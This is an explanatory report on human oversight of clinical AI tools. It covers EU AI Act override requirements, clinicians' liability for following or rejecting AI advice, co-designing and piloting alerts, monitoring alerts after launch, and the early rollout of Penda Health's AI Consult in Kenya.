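European law comes closer to describing a power to disagree. The European Commission's *Article 14* page, which shows the AI Act as amended in July 2026, states that designers of high-risk AI systems must make human oversight possible. In the Act's original wording, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the people who oversee a system must be able to understand its capacities and limitations, remain aware of automation bias and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to decide not to use the system,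 or to "disregard, override or reverse the output".

Medical AI counts as high-risk if the device it belongs to needs an independent conformity assessment, as most diagnostic AI does. The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act, and Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* reports that it moved the date for medical devices from August 2, 2027, to August 2, 2028. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* also gives the 2028 date, which is now in Article 113. Stand-alone high-risk systems in fields such as employment and education have an earlier date of December 2, 2027.

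Manufacturers' associations wanted to meet the AI requirements through medical device law alone, and the European Parliament proposed a change in that direction. The final compromise kept both sets of rules, so from August 2028 manufacturers must satisfy Article 14 as well as the device regulations.

An override function does not guarantee that anyone can use it. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act focuses on providers, the companies that supply AI systems, and does not deal adequately with design and context as causes of automation bias. A manufacturer can tell users about automation bias and give them a clear "reject" button, but it cannot control how many patients each nurse has or whether her manager asks why she pressed it.

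### Four outcomes and who is liable

Fear of being sued is one reason it is hard for doctors to disagree with the AI. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) analyses this risk under English law. A doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion would accept what she did and that opinion stands up to logical scrutiny, so a wrong choice alone does not make her liable. The patient must also prove, on the balance of probabilities, that the negligence caused harm.

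| | The advice proves right | The advice proves wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor follows it | Usually no harm and no claim | Defensible if she had good reason to rely on the tool for this patient |
| The doctor rejects it | Defensible if she had a good clinical reason | Usually no harm and no claim |

Berz gives the example of an early-detection tool that misses a brain tumour. The doctor orders no further tests, and by the time anyone finds the tumour the harm is irreversible. If the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which issues guidance for the National Health Service, had recommended the tool, relying on it would at first sight be reasonable. That would change if the doctor had used it outside its intended purpose, if nobody had validated it for patients like hers, or if other evidence pointed to a tumour. For example, a doctor who accepted a negative result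 for a patient with a newly weak arm and weeks of morning headaches would have trouble defending herself.

A doctor may dismiss an AI tool's flag when the tool has correctly identified a tumour. Berz argues that a doctor can have a duty to follow such advice only if three conditions hold: the use of the tool is lawful and suitable for the patient, a body such as NICE has endorsed it, and the doctor can understand in clinical terms why it gave this result. Even then, she may reject the advice if she can explain why. English doctors currently have no general duty to follow AI recommendations.

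Software that outperforms the average doctor may not outperform a particular doctor, or may not do so for a particular patient, so the tool's average accuracy doesn't prove that the doctor was wrong to disagree with it. To win a claim, the patient must also show that the doctor's mistake probably caused the harm, and cannot do so if prompt treatment would have had only a 30 percent chance of preventing it.

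Cases in which a doctor accepts correct AI advice or rejects wrong advice rarely reach a court. Yet a doctor who accepts a correct result without looking at the scan has been as careless as one who accepts a wrong result that way. Rejecting bad advice prevents a harm that nobody sees, and the doctor may have to fill in a form for doing so.

Berz's three conditions are a proposal for how courts should reason, and her article doesn't cover generative AI. It also concerns doctors, whereas the nurse on the night ward is accountable for following a protocol. English courts already expect clinicians to explain departures from an established protocol, so the nurse should record the walk to the bathroom and the result of the second reading.

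Giorgetti and colleagues note that several parties can share liability with the clinician, including the manufacturer and a hospital that designed a poor workflow. But they worry that clinicians will become a "liability sponge", a term they take from Elish and Hwang, and absorb more of the blame than their part in the decision justifies. A physician who had 20 seconds to approve an order would be easy to name in a claim because her signature is on the order.

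### When agreeing is safer for the clinician

The patient is best served if the clinician weighs the two possible mistakes by how much harm each would do. The clinician may weigh them by how much blame each would bring. Let r be the blame she expects for rejecting advice that proves right, and f the blame for following advice that proves wrong. If p is the probability that the advice is right, rejecting it brings less expected blame when

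p × r < (1 − p) × f, which rearranges to p < f / (f + r)

The night ward's threshold of 0.25 is based on the assumption that responding to a true alert does three times as much good as responding to a false one does harm. After seeing the patient, the clinician should therefore reject the advice if she puts the probability that the alert is true below 25 percent. But if she expects 19 times as much blame for a wrong rejection as for a wrong acceptance, she would protect herself by rejecting the advice only below 5 percent. At 15 percent, she would risk less blame by following the advice, even though rejecting it would be better for the patient.

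Extra paperwork for overrides lowers the clinician's cutoff further. If nobody ever questions a clinician who followed the AI, f is zero, and rejecting advice is never the safer choice for her, no matter how weak the advice is.

Endorsement by a body such as NICE could have a similar effect. It makes following the tool easier to defend and requires clinicians to explain departing from it. That is reasonable when the tool is good, but a nervous clinician may notice only the need to explain a departure. Berz insists that blind reliance on a result that contradicts the clinical signs can itself be negligent.

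Good records reduce the risk in both directions. Berz describes two English cases on missing evidence. In *Keefe*, the court viewed an injured worker's evidence more favourably because the employer had failed to carry out mandatory noise assessments. In *Shawe-Lincoln*, the court declined to treat a missing call log the same way, because nobody had a duty to keep it. By the same reasoning, a hospital that loses AI output it had a duty to keep could weaken its own defence.

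The EU AI Act will require hospitals to keep the logs of high-risk systems for at least six months. A patient may sue years later, so a hospital would be wise to store the score, what the screen displayed and the clinician's reason in the patient's record. A short reason is usually enough. "Pulse 108 after walking, 84 after ten minutes' rest" takes a few seconds to type and lets a reviewer see what the nurse knew.

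### AMIA's proposal

In AMIA's four loops, the clinician's check is only one part of oversight. AMIA wants more oversight as the potential harm increases, with the strictest regulation for systems that act without a clinician. It is especially concerned about systems that keep learning, because their performance can drift and their advice can differ from place to place or month to month.

AMIA wants AI tools to carry standard information, including indications and contraindications, as drug labels do. This would directly help a clinician who disagrees with a tool. If the night ward's tool came with a warning that its developers had not tested it on patients with epidurals, a nurse could cite the warning instead of relying on her own standing to challenge the software. AMIA also wants humans to review a system's explanations and documentation, and does not accept a second AI as the only reviewer.

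AMIA's proposal treats advice that passes through a clinician as generally lower risk than autonomous action, but a tool whose advice nobody feels able to refuse is not much safer than one that acts alone. AMIA recognizes elsewhere that a clinician's check is not enough, and it asks for experts who are "empowered", but it proposes no specific protection for the nurse or physician who uses that power.

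AMIA prefers enforceable federal law to a patchwork of state rules. A hospital group that works in several states could face conflicting rules, and clinicians could end up making different decisions in similar cases. The drawback is that federal law could take longer than a state law, a hospital policy or a nurses' union contract. On matters such as discipline and staffing, the union contract may also be the more natural place for a rule.

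A rule stating only that clinical judgement takes precedence over the AI would change little for a nurse on the night ward. To give her practical authority to disagree, it would have to let her delay a protocol step for a stated clinical reason, name a physician who must answer her call within a set time, and protect her from discipline if she acted in good faith and the alert turned out to be right.

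### The case against unrestricted overrides

Strong protection for disagreement has a drawback, because clinicians also reject good advice. In the Harvard study, reviewers examined overrides by the 62 primary care clinicians with the highest override rates and found about a third inappropriate. If clinicians may dismiss any warning without explanation, these errors continue, and the hospital cannot find out which ones it could have prevented.

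Discretion can also produce unequal care. Suppose a hospital's sepsis tool sends 100 correct alerts for patients who speak the staff's language and 100 for patients who need an interpreter. Staff act on 90 of the first group's alerts and 70 of the second's. The tool performs equally well for both groups, but staff are three times as likely to dismiss a correct alert for a patient who needs an interpreter. A manager who saw only the overall dismissal rate of 20 percent would miss this difference.

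Forcing staff to follow the tool would remove that difference, but it could create or preserve others. According to The Regulatory Review, Price points out that fewer than 5 percent of the AI systems the FDA approved between 2012 and 2020 disclosed the racial make-up of their data. Suppose a second tool detects 80 of 100 true cases in one group and 60 of 100 in another. It misses 20 patients in the first group and 40 in the second. Obeying every alert does not help these patients, who need a clinician free to act without one.

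Jabbour and colleagues' experiment with biased image models showed that clinicians do not reliably correct such bias either. Price prefers testing AI systems with little clinician oversight before they reach the market and auditing random samples of their output afterwards. That would leave clinicians fewer errors to catch, though some patients will always differ from those in the tests.

Berz describes a study that supports using both doctors' and AI's judgement. It used more than 40,000 diagnoses of about 2,100 written cases. Groups of AI models were more accurate than 85 percent of the doctors, but groups that combined doctors and AI did better than either alone, because doctors and AI made different mistakes. The benefit would disappear if the doctors simply adopted the AI's answers or ignored them.

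A hospital could therefore restrict overrides where the danger is greatest and allow them freely elsewhere. It might require a second opinion before anyone dismisses an alert about a life-threatening drug allergy, but let a nurse postpone a routine blood test for ten minutes on her own. Restricting overrides further could delay treatment that patients need, as the nearly hard stop did in the warfarin trial.

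### Reviewing reasons without punishing disagreement

To find the bad overrides without discouraging the good ones, a hospital has to examine the reasons for a decision, not only whether the clinician agreed with the AI. Suppose the nurse postponed or declined the protocol's tests 12 times last month. Reviewers read the charts and find that she was right nine times. In two other cases, a faulty blood pressure cuff had given a reassuring second reading, and in the last, she had not gone back to the patient. The first nine cases are evidence about the alert, the next two are a reason to replace the cuff, and only the last is a reason to talk to her. A manager who penalized her for all 12 would learn none of this, and she would probably draw blood from every flagged patient the following month.

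Reviewers should also examine cases where staff followed the AI. If they read only the charts of staff who disagreed, following bad advice carries no risk of criticism, and f in the formula stays at zero. A sample of, say, 30 accepted and 30 rejected recommendations would expose both kinds of mistake. Reviewers should judge each decision on what the clinician could have known at the time, preferably before learning how the patient fared, because a patient's later death can make a sensible decision look reckless.

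Whether a clinician has a good reason to disagree with the AI depends on what the clinician wants to do instead. Berz would not accept unease alone as grounds for refusing to use an endorsed tool, but would accept evidence that the patient falls outside the group the tool was designed for. That standard is fair for withholding a recommended treatment but too strict for a nurse who wants to do more than the AI suggests. If a patient with a low score looks unwell to her, her unease should justify calling a physician, since an unnecessary call takes a few minutes.

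If the clinician and the AI still disagree after a second look, Berz considers letting another algorithm settle the dispute, asking a second physician, or discussing both views with the patient. Another algorithm is quick and consistent but can miss the context. A second physician can examine the patient, but this takes time and she has biases of her own. Patients should know about a serious disagreement, but Berz doubts it is fair to ask them to choose between two authorities they cannot assess. For high-stakes decisions, she suggests automatically referring the case to a human reviewer, perhaps combined with algorithmic analysis.

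A second opinion may take half an hour to arrange at night, so the protocol should also state what happens in the meantime. Drawing blood is usually a safe default because it does not commit anyone to a treatment. Decisions with serious risks on both sides, such as whether to stop a blood thinner, have no safe default, so the physician on call has to come to the bedside.

Some conduct deserves discipline, such as dismissing every alert unread or fabricating a second reading. A hospital can base that discipline on what the clinician failed to do for the patient, so it does not need a rule against disagreeing with the software.

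## Designing with staff, testing silently and running a pilot

The nurse who wanted her patient to rest before a blood test was constrained by a protocol someone else had written. If a night nurse had helped write it, it might have allowed ten minutes for a second reading from the start. Staff usually have the most influence over a tool while it is being designed, because changing it after launch means persuading a committee.

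Many hospitals seem to have done little of this early work. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Research Reveals Gaps in Oversight of Artificial Intelligence for Radiology* (2025) describes a survey in which about a quarter of US hospitals were using FDA-cleared AI imaging tools in 2022, with little comprehensive piloting or monitoring.

### Co-design, consultation and training

In co-design, the staff who will use a tool help decide its purpose, behaviour and appearance, and they can change or reject it. In consultation, staff give their opinions and the designers decide. Training comes after these decisions and teaches staff to use the tool.

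Co-design, consultation and training differ in what happens when staff object. Suppose the night nurses tell the designers that a 15-minute limit for blood tests is unworkable when each nurse looks after eight patients. In co-design, no limit goes into the protocol until the group agrees on one that works. In consultation, the designers may note the objection and keep the limit. In a training session, the instructor can only explain how to record a late test.

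Good support at launch is easily confused with co-design. In TechTarget's *6 clinician training strategies for AI clinical decision support*, Colin Walsh of Vanderbilt University Medical Center says that clinicians who champion a new tool sit with their colleagues when it goes live, so nobody has to search for help. This probably makes the first week easier, but the champions' role is to help the launch succeed rather than to reconsider it.

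In *Participatory Design of AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Rambach, Gleim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 studies that involved clinical staff in developing or testing AI tools. Only eight explicitly used terms such as co-design, co-creation or participatory design. More often, researchers called their work user-centred or iterative, which can mean anything from sharing decisions with staff to testing the usability of a finished screen. The review counted consultation as participation because few studies would have qualified otherwise.

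Rambach and colleagues also cite critics who warn that participation can be symbolic, or that designers can use feedback to justify decisions they have already made. A hospital can guard against this by recording what staff asked for, what changed as a result, and why the designers refused the other requests. If several workshops led only to cosmetic changes, they were probably consultation at best.

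### Whose views the designers hear

Lack of time and difficulty keeping the same people involved throughout were among the most common barriers in the studies that Rambach and colleagues reviewed. Six two-hour workshops with eight members of staff take 96 hours of staff time. If the hospital doesn't pay for those hours or find cover on the ward, most of those who come will have a research interest, a flexible schedule or no children to pick up.

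Volunteers may also like the tool more than their colleagues do. Suppose 10 of a unit's 60 staff volunteer, and eight of them want the alert, but only 20 of the other 50 do. The designers hear 80 percent support, while support across the whole unit is 47 percent. Managers who choose the participants can cause a similar error. *Needs and barriers of healthcare teams to implement real-time AI*, a field study of a cardiothoracic intensive care unit, had 14 participants. The researchers acknowledge that the unit's leaders helped identify interviewees and that some roles were missing. Drawing names from the rota, with paid time for those who accept, would give a better cross-section.

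Physicians took part in nearly all of the studies in Rambach and colleagues' review, nurses in many, and other professions only occasionally. Brad Goettl, chief nursing officer of the American Nurses Enterprise, is more worried. He tells Hagland (2026), in *Brad Goettl wants bedside nurses to help decide how hospitals use AI*, that some AI companies employ physicians but no nurses, and that hospitals sometimes give nurses tools that may not solve their problem. Goettl has a stake in the matter because he speaks for a nursing organization, but he makes the useful point that an informatics nurse who understands the software may not be the clinical expert. To redesign an emergency department, he would also want a nurse who works in triage.

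Night staff are easy to leave out of the design process because most meetings take place during the day. They may know that only one physician covers four wards after midnight, or that a lactate result that takes 20 minutes at noon takes an hour at night. Either could cause a response protocol that worked well in a daytime test to fail at night. Designers could hold some sessions at the start of a night shift, or send an observer to the ward at 2 a.m.

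### Eight stages

Each stage of a project needs criteria for stopping, because people become more reluctant to give up with every month of work. The stages below would suit the night ward's deterioration tool.

| Stage | Who takes part | Output | Reason to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe the work | Nurses and physicians on day and night shifts, with an observer | A record of who notices deterioration, when, and what delays treatment | Staff already recognize these patients in time |
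| Agree the problem | The same staff, managers and patients | One stated problem, with a baseline figure | The groups want the tool for incompatible purposes |
| Decide whether an alert is needed | Staff, and people who know the existing systems | A choice between an alert, a passive display, more staff or no change | A simpler remedy would work as well |
| Test prototypes | Staff who would receive the alert, including sceptics | A screen and a response protocol | Users misread the score or cannot respond in time |
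| Run in silent mode | Data scientists, and clinicians who review charts | Alert volume, timing, accuracy and a proposed threshold | Alerts exceed staff time or mostly come too late |
| Show alerts to a small group | All shifts on one or two wards | Measured responses and workload | Treatment problems, or a burden above the agreed limit |
| Expand | More wards, in random order | A comparison with wards still waiting | The benefit does not appear on new wards |
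| Review after launch | A named owner, ward staff and chart reviewers | A decision to keep, change or retire the alert | Nobody can show that the alert still helps |

A team observing a night ward might find that nurses spot most deteriorating patients without help, then wait 40 minutes for a physician to answer the phone. An alert would tell the nurses what they already know. The New South Wales Agency for Clinical Innovation's *AI system implementation issues and risk mitigation* notes that a hospital may not need new AI if a conventional solution is better or there is no problem to fix, and that layering systems increases complexity. Here, a second physician at night might help more than a model.

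Accuracy alone does not justify an alert either. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* advises clinicians to reject an accurate model if its inputs are cumbersome to obtain or its output does not help them decide. A score that requires nurses to enter six extra readings could take more time than it saves.

Prototype tests should include the work of checking the AI, at a realistic pace. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) reports on four co-design workshops about overseeing software that grades student tests. Participants had 20 minutes to check the grades of 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every one and found this ineffective and frustrating. They wanted a clearer account of their responsibilities and more insight into where the AI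 was weak.

Grading tests is far from medicine, and the participants came from psychology and computer science. But they discovered that the job was unworkable only by trying to do it, and a discussion of screen layouts could easily have missed that. A hospital could try a similar exercise by asking a physician to handle five mock alerts while a colleague pages her about something else.

### Sepsis Watch at Duke

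Duke University Hospital in North Carolina used a sepsis tool called Sepsis Watch in its emergency department, which receives about 80,000 visits a year. *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* reports that, by the hospital's own definition, more than 20 percent of adults admitted through the department developed sepsis, and nearly 68 percent of sepsis occurred within 24 hours of the patient's arrival. These figures explain the choice of department. High prevalence also raises the positive predictive value (PPV), but the 20 percent figure covers only admitted patients, and sepsis must be less common among all patients who visit the department.

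The researchers trained a deep learning model on 42,000 hospital encounters, using patients' histories, vital signs, blood tests and medications. Every hour, the model estimates the chance that a patient will meet the definition of sepsis within the next four hours. If a patient worsens just after an update, staff could get up to an hour less warning.

At Duke, a team of clinicians, administrators and data scientists designed the workflow for acting on the model's output, and a web application to display patients, while they built the model. Clinicians could therefore influence the model and the workflow while both could still be changed. If the workflow is designed last, staff have to fit their shifts around a finished model.

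Duke also assigned nurses from the hospital's rapid response team, who normally go to patients whose condition suddenly worsens, to monitor the application and call the emergency physician about patients at risk. A nurse could look into a case before interrupting anyone, much as pharmacists did in the better-performing studies of drug alerts. This saved physicians time by using nurses' time instead.

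Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues (2020) described the tool's introduction in *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*. According to a later review, *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management*, the pilot lasted six months and the system was available 99.34 percent of the time. On an average day, 14 patients met the sepsis criteria and seven were at high risk. If these were separate patients, the nurses had about 21 to consider each day, which would take three and a half hours if each took ten minutes. The availability figure also implies about 29 hours without the tool over six months, so staff needed a way to tell whether a blank screen meant an outage or no patients to review.

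The review credits the tool with improving sepsis care, but the figures it gives are from before the launch, when 62.16 percent of patients received antibiotics within the three-hour target and 89.83 percent had blood cultures as recommended. Without matching figures from the pilot, they cannot show whether care improved. The other pilot results show that the system ran reliably and produced a workload that a hospital could plan for, which is about what a pilot should establish before a larger comparison.

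If another hospital bought the model but left out the nurses, it would be installing a different system. It would also need to test the model on its own patients, as Valan and colleagues did using records of 205,005 encounters at four emergency departments of Summa Health, a community health system.

### What silent mode can measure

Silent mode uses live data, so it can expose problems that a test on past records misses. For example, an old record may list a lactate result at 2:00 a.m., when the nurse drew the blood, even though the result reached the EHR at 3:10. A retrospective test could give the model that result 70 minutes before it was available, while a silent run provides it only after it reaches the EHR.

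*Translating machine learning innovations into clinical practice*, an editorial introducing a collection of articles, argues that researchers cannot learn from old records whether a model's inputs will be available at the point of care or whether clinicians will use its predictions. Yet most articles in the collection did not reach silent testing or prospective trials. In emergency medicine, *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine* found that eight of 20 studies had evaluated AI in live or prospective settings. Some of those eight tested a tool at several sites and found that it performed worse than it had on past records.

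Alert volume, timing and accuracy are straightforward to measure in a silent run. Alert volume shows whether staff would have time to respond, especially on the busiest shifts. Timing shows how long before deterioration the alert would have come, and whether a clinician had already acted. Accuracy includes sensitivity, PPV and calibration, for the whole ward and for different patient groups. *Evolution of deep learning for structural magnetic resonance imaging analysis*, a review of AI for Alzheimer's disease, adds failure handling, such as what happens when a scan is unusable. Its recommendations rest on general guidance, because researchers have not yet completed comparable trials in that field.

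Once staff can see alerts, they may respond to a correct one and prevent the deterioration it predicted, which makes the alert look false. This cannot happen in a silent run because nobody treats a patient based on the score. Ordinary care still prevents some deterioration, however, so the results need a chart review.

A team can also use the log to work out the maximum number of patients the alert could have helped. Suppose the surgical unit's model produces 32 true alerts in a silent run, and chart reviewers find that staff had already begun the right treatment before 20 of them. The alert could have helped at most 12 patients, however well staff responded. A team that hoped to help 25 would have grounds to stop.

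Staff do not see alerts in silent mode, so it cannot show whether nurses would believe them, how their responses would change after three months of false alerts, or whether physicians would treat patients differently. A silent run of any length cannot measure alert fatigue or reveal harms such as a delayed drug or a physician who becomes less vigilant because no alert has appeared.

During a silent run, reviewers may find a flagged patient in the log who is still in the hospital and untreated. Calling the ward might save the patient, but the run would no longer be silent in that case. Reviewers who read the charts a week later don't face this choice, though someone could object that the hospital had the information all along. One answer is to have a clinician check the very highest scores the same day, call the ward if necessary, and mark those cases in the results.

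### From a background run to a small group

NYU Langone Health in New York follows roughly this sequence. Its chief health informatics officer, Paul Testa, told TechTarget that the health system runs a tool in the background and watches it "for months at a time". Physicians and informatics staff study the results with a group that rapidly compares versions of a design. The health system then turns on live alerts for some physicians. For example, with a tool for high-risk diagnoses in the emergency department, a small group of physician leaders would judge whether the alerts were accurate, timely and relevant.

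Physician leaders are a sensible choice for checking what an alert recommends, but their reactions are a poor guide to how other staff will respond. They know the tool, have an interest in its success and can disagree with it at little risk to themselves. A hospital that wants to measure responses should next try the alert with ordinary staff on all shifts.

Testa also said that clinicians immediately dismissed alerts whose reasoning they did not understand, and that dismissals fell once the first screen showed each factor's weight. He gave no figures. Without a chart review, the drop could also mean that clinicians accepted more wrong advice.

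### A scorecard for the pilot

Walsh says that hospitals often don't decide carefully which measures they hope a tool will improve before they turn it on. They also often don't decide which results would make them stop using it. Suppose the surgical unit pilots its alert at setting A for eight weeks, or 112 twelve-hour shifts, and treats 1,000 patients in that time. All figures below are invented.

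| Measure | How to count it | Result | Limit agreed beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts per shift | System log, with the busiest shift listed separately | 1.1 on average, 4 at most | Pause above 5 in any shift |
| PPV | Reviewers judge whether the patient needed action at the time | 32 of 128 (25%) | Revise below 15% |
| Appropriate response | Share of true alerts acted on, and unnecessary treatment after false ones | 20 of 32 (63%); 3 patients treated unnecessarily | Revise below 50%, or above 5 patients |
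| Time | Minutes until someone reaches the bedside, and minutes spent there | Median 12 to arrive, 10 spent | Revise above 30 to arrive |
| Missed cases | Search for patients who needed action but had no alert | 8 of 40 | Revise above 12 |
| Differences between groups | Share of true cases that triggered an alert, by group | 5 of 8 patients with an interpreter, 27 of 32 others | Investigate a gap above 10 points |
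| Staff burden | Anonymous survey, with nights and days separate | 5 of 10 night nurses and 3 of 20 day nurses say alerts delayed other care | Pause if over a third of any group agree |

The pilot should pause because half the night nurses report delays to other care, even though the averages look good. Across all 30 nurses, the share is 27 percent, low enough for the pilot to continue. The hospital would find the problem only if it had invited night staff to answer and counted their answers separately.

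The tool caught 63 percent of cases among patients who needed an interpreter and 84 percent among the others. But the first group had only eight cases, and catching one more would have raised its figure to 75 percent. Eight cases are too few to show whether the tool is unfair. The hospital could compare the same groups in the silent log, which can cover more wards and many more patients without any extra interruptions.

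Other results are imprecise too. With 128 alerts, a measured PPV of 25 percent means the true value could be between about 18 and 33 percent. With 40 cases, a measured sensitivity of 80 percent could be anywhere from 65 to 90 percent. A pilot of this size cannot show whether fewer patients die, but it can reveal common problems and may catch some rare ones. In the warfarin trial, four treatment problems followed 194 hard stops. At the same rate, this pilot would have two or three, but someone would have to look for them.

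Reviewers should also check whether staff recognized the eight patients the tool missed as quickly as they recognized similar patients before the pilot. If staff were slower, they may have been taking the absence of an alert as reassurance.

A limit is useful only if someone can enforce it, so a named clinician on each shift should have the authority to switch the alert off if there is immediate danger, without waiting for the project team. Breaches of the other limits can wait for a weekly meeting. Any rule that lets the software change its own threshold should stay off during the pilot, or the results will mix data from several thresholds.

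### Expanding to more wards

If the pilot succeeds, the hospital still has to find out whether the alert improves care. It could turn the alert on in one ward after another, in random order, as in the Dutch drug-alert trial, and compare wards with and without it. It could measure outcomes suggested in the review of Alzheimer's imaging: changes in decisions, review time, additional tests and errors with clinical consequences.

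Comparing results before and after a model is introduced is easier but less reliable. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* describes a different sepsis model from Duke's, used in two emergency departments. After its introduction, the share of patients who received all the recommended sepsis care rose by 5.0 percentage points, and in-hospital sepsis-related mortality fell by 1.9 points. Patients also received antibiotics sooner in the roughly 55 percent of cases where nurses reported notifying a physician or other provider, which may plausibly explain the fall in mortality.

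These are among the more promising results for any sepsis model because they include data on deaths. But other changes in the hospitals could have contributed, and nurses may have notified providers about patients who were more obviously ill. Patients in the kidney-alert trial did equally badly overall with or without alerts, which is a reason to want a concurrent comparison before crediting the sepsis model.

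### Whether co-design improves care

There is fair evidence that involving staff changes the tool. Rambach and colleagues found that staff involvement mainly helped designers work out what users needed, fit models to clinical work and design explanations. In several projects, staff also influenced which data developers used and how they labelled the data, which can affect the tool's accuracy as well as its appearance. Fairness and bias rarely came up.

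Evidence about use is weaker. Rambach and colleagues cite earlier research in which participatory methods increased acceptance of a technology, but people can accept a tool that does nothing for patients. Faas and colleagues' workshops provide evidence about satisfaction and motivation. They produced ideas for a screen that would make oversight more meaningful to people, but did not show whether its users would catch more errors. Clinicians rated the enhanced heart-failure alert as more usable than a commercial one, but this evidence has the same limitation.

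The Dutch drug-alert trial comes closest to showing that designing with staff affects care. A panel of clinicians chose the warnings, and patients then received fewer high-risk drug combinations. But the trial compared the new alerts with whatever each unit had before, so it did not test whether involving clinicians in the choice made a difference. An outside expert working alone might have drawn up an equally good list. The evidence for Sepsis Watch has the same gap, because no other department used a version designed without clinicians that could serve as a comparison.

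A hospital group could test whether redesigning alerts with staff improves responses to them. Half its wards would get a vendor's standard alert and the other half a version that staff had redesigned, with the same model and threshold. If the redesigned version did not improve responses, the design workshops would be hard to justify on clinical grounds. Whatever the result, staff might have a claim to take part in decisions that reshape their work.

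### Finding alerts that malfunction

An alert that worked at launch can fail later even if nobody has changed it. In *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025) developed a way to find such alerts among about 1,500 interruptive alerts at the Mayo Clinic. They first used the EHR's reporting tools to count overrides in hospital encounters from January to June 2023, excluding drug interaction and allergy warnings. Eleven alerts accounted for nearly half the overrides.

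The researchers ranked the alerts in two ways. One method ignored context and looked for the largest totals and for sudden changes, such as a doubling in frequency. The other sorted the overrides by site, profession and department before ranking the alerts, which took more steps but showed who was receiving the alerts. Both methods picked out the same alerts. Eight had been stable for months, and three had risen sharply.

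Next, they showed the results to a panel of more than 30 clinicians, managers and technical staff, who could explain many of the overrides in one session. The most frequent alert prompted physicians to verify a patient's home medicines. It fired if they opened the list before the pharmacist had finished checking it, and they overrode it 99 percent of the time. Another alert prompted nurses to arrange a suicide assessment because of an old diagnosis such as depression, whatever the reason for the admission. About half of all interruptions involved regulation or compliance, so the hospital could not just delete them.

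The panel did not recognize an alert about patients in the wrong type of isolation. The alert had surged in April 2023, mostly at one site, but a technical group found no fault in its logic. Interviews with clinical staff revealed the cause. The Mayo Clinic had just ended universal masking for COVID-19, so isolation precautions on the wards had changed, but the alert's rule had not. The alert also went to bedside nurses, many of them new, who thought that monitoring isolation was the infection control team's job. Al Wahsh and colleagues recommended sending it silently to that team instead.

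The method is cheap and quick because it uses existing software and meetings. Its main weakness is that it relies on overrides to find faulty alerts. The researchers class the alerts that staff override most often as malfunctioning, although some overrides may be correct responses to a sensible reminder. An alert that fails to fire produces no overrides and would never reach the panel. The researchers also give no override rates from after the redesign, so it is unclear how much the correction helped.

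A hospital with AI alerts would need to add a search for missed patients and a regular calibration check, since a model can become less accurate as patients and treatments change. It also needs someone to act on the findings. At the Mayo Clinic, new alerts had a follow-up report within months of launch, but Al Wahsh and colleagues found it was unclear who on the clinical side was responsible for improving them afterwards. *Healthcare AI governance needs post launch control* recommends a named owner for each tool, a visible way for clinicians to raise concerns, and a review whenever the model or the workflow changes.

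### Twelve studies with no reported oversight

In *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, Yesil (2026) summarizes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments and concludes that oversight "vanishes the moment the software goes live". Nearly all the projects had involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the tool after launch.

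That goes further than the finding, which covers only what researchers reported. Researchers may submit a paper about a launch before any long-term review has started. One committee may also review all of a hospital's alerts, as at the Mayo Clinic, and a paper about a single tool could easily leave that out. Rambach and colleagues faced the same problem with staff involvement, and recorded missing details as "not reported" instead of assuming there had been no involvement.

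Researchers also tend to report what checklists require. Evans (2026) observes that where no guidance on methods exists, researchers may come to rely on reporting guidelines instead, which set out the minimum a paper should contain. If a guideline has no item on oversight after launch, researchers may not describe that oversight or think to plan it.

Twelve studies is also a small sample. Even if they were a random sample of deployments and had reported everything, finding no formal oversight in any of them would be compatible with a true rate of formal oversight as high as 22 percent. Published projects are not a random sample, and they could be better or worse than average. Yesil's short summary doesn't explain how the reviewers chose the studies.

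Still, other sources suggest that the missing reports reflect a real gap in monitoring. *From Algorithm to Bedside* states, without giving a count, that most clinical AI tools in use are never systematically re-evaluated and that funding for this is rare. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* reviewed 39 sources and found only one guideline on monitoring, which gave limited advice about which measures or statistics to use. A hospital that wanted to monitor its tools well would have had to work out much of the method itself. Future papers could settle part of the question by stating who reviews the tool after launch and what that person last changed.

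## AI Consult in Kenya, from design to randomized trial

AI Consult is one of the few clinical AI tools whose published accounts cover the first design, a rebuild and a randomized trial. It uses a language model to comment on clinicians' notes at Penda Health, a company with 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers see most of the patients there. They study for three years and spend a fourth under supervision, then diagnose and prescribe on their own, often without a senior colleague to ask.

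In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) describe how Penda developed the tool. The company began with fixed-rule reminders for some common conditions. Together with other efforts to improve quality, these raised adherence to guidelines from a national baseline of 40 percent to over 90 percent within a year. But the rules could not cover the variety of problems patients bring to a clinic. In February 2024, Penda added a button to its EHR that sent the notes from a visit to an OpenAI language model and returned its comments.

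### The on-request version

Clinicians decided when to press the button for help. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) reports that its use rose from 4 to 47 percent of visits over eight months. Korom and colleagues give a figure of about 60 percent, perhaps from a later date. Even at that higher rate, about 40 percent of visits went unchecked.

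Obong'o and colleagues also collected the views of 42 staff. Some had feared at first that the AI would replace them, but their trust grew with training and support from colleagues. It fell when the model recommended drugs that were unavailable in Kenya or mistook a cough syrup for an antibiotic. Several clinicians used the button only for complex cases. A clinician who is wrongly confident about a simple case has no reason to ask for a check, so the researchers advise developers to look for alternatives to tools that work only on request.

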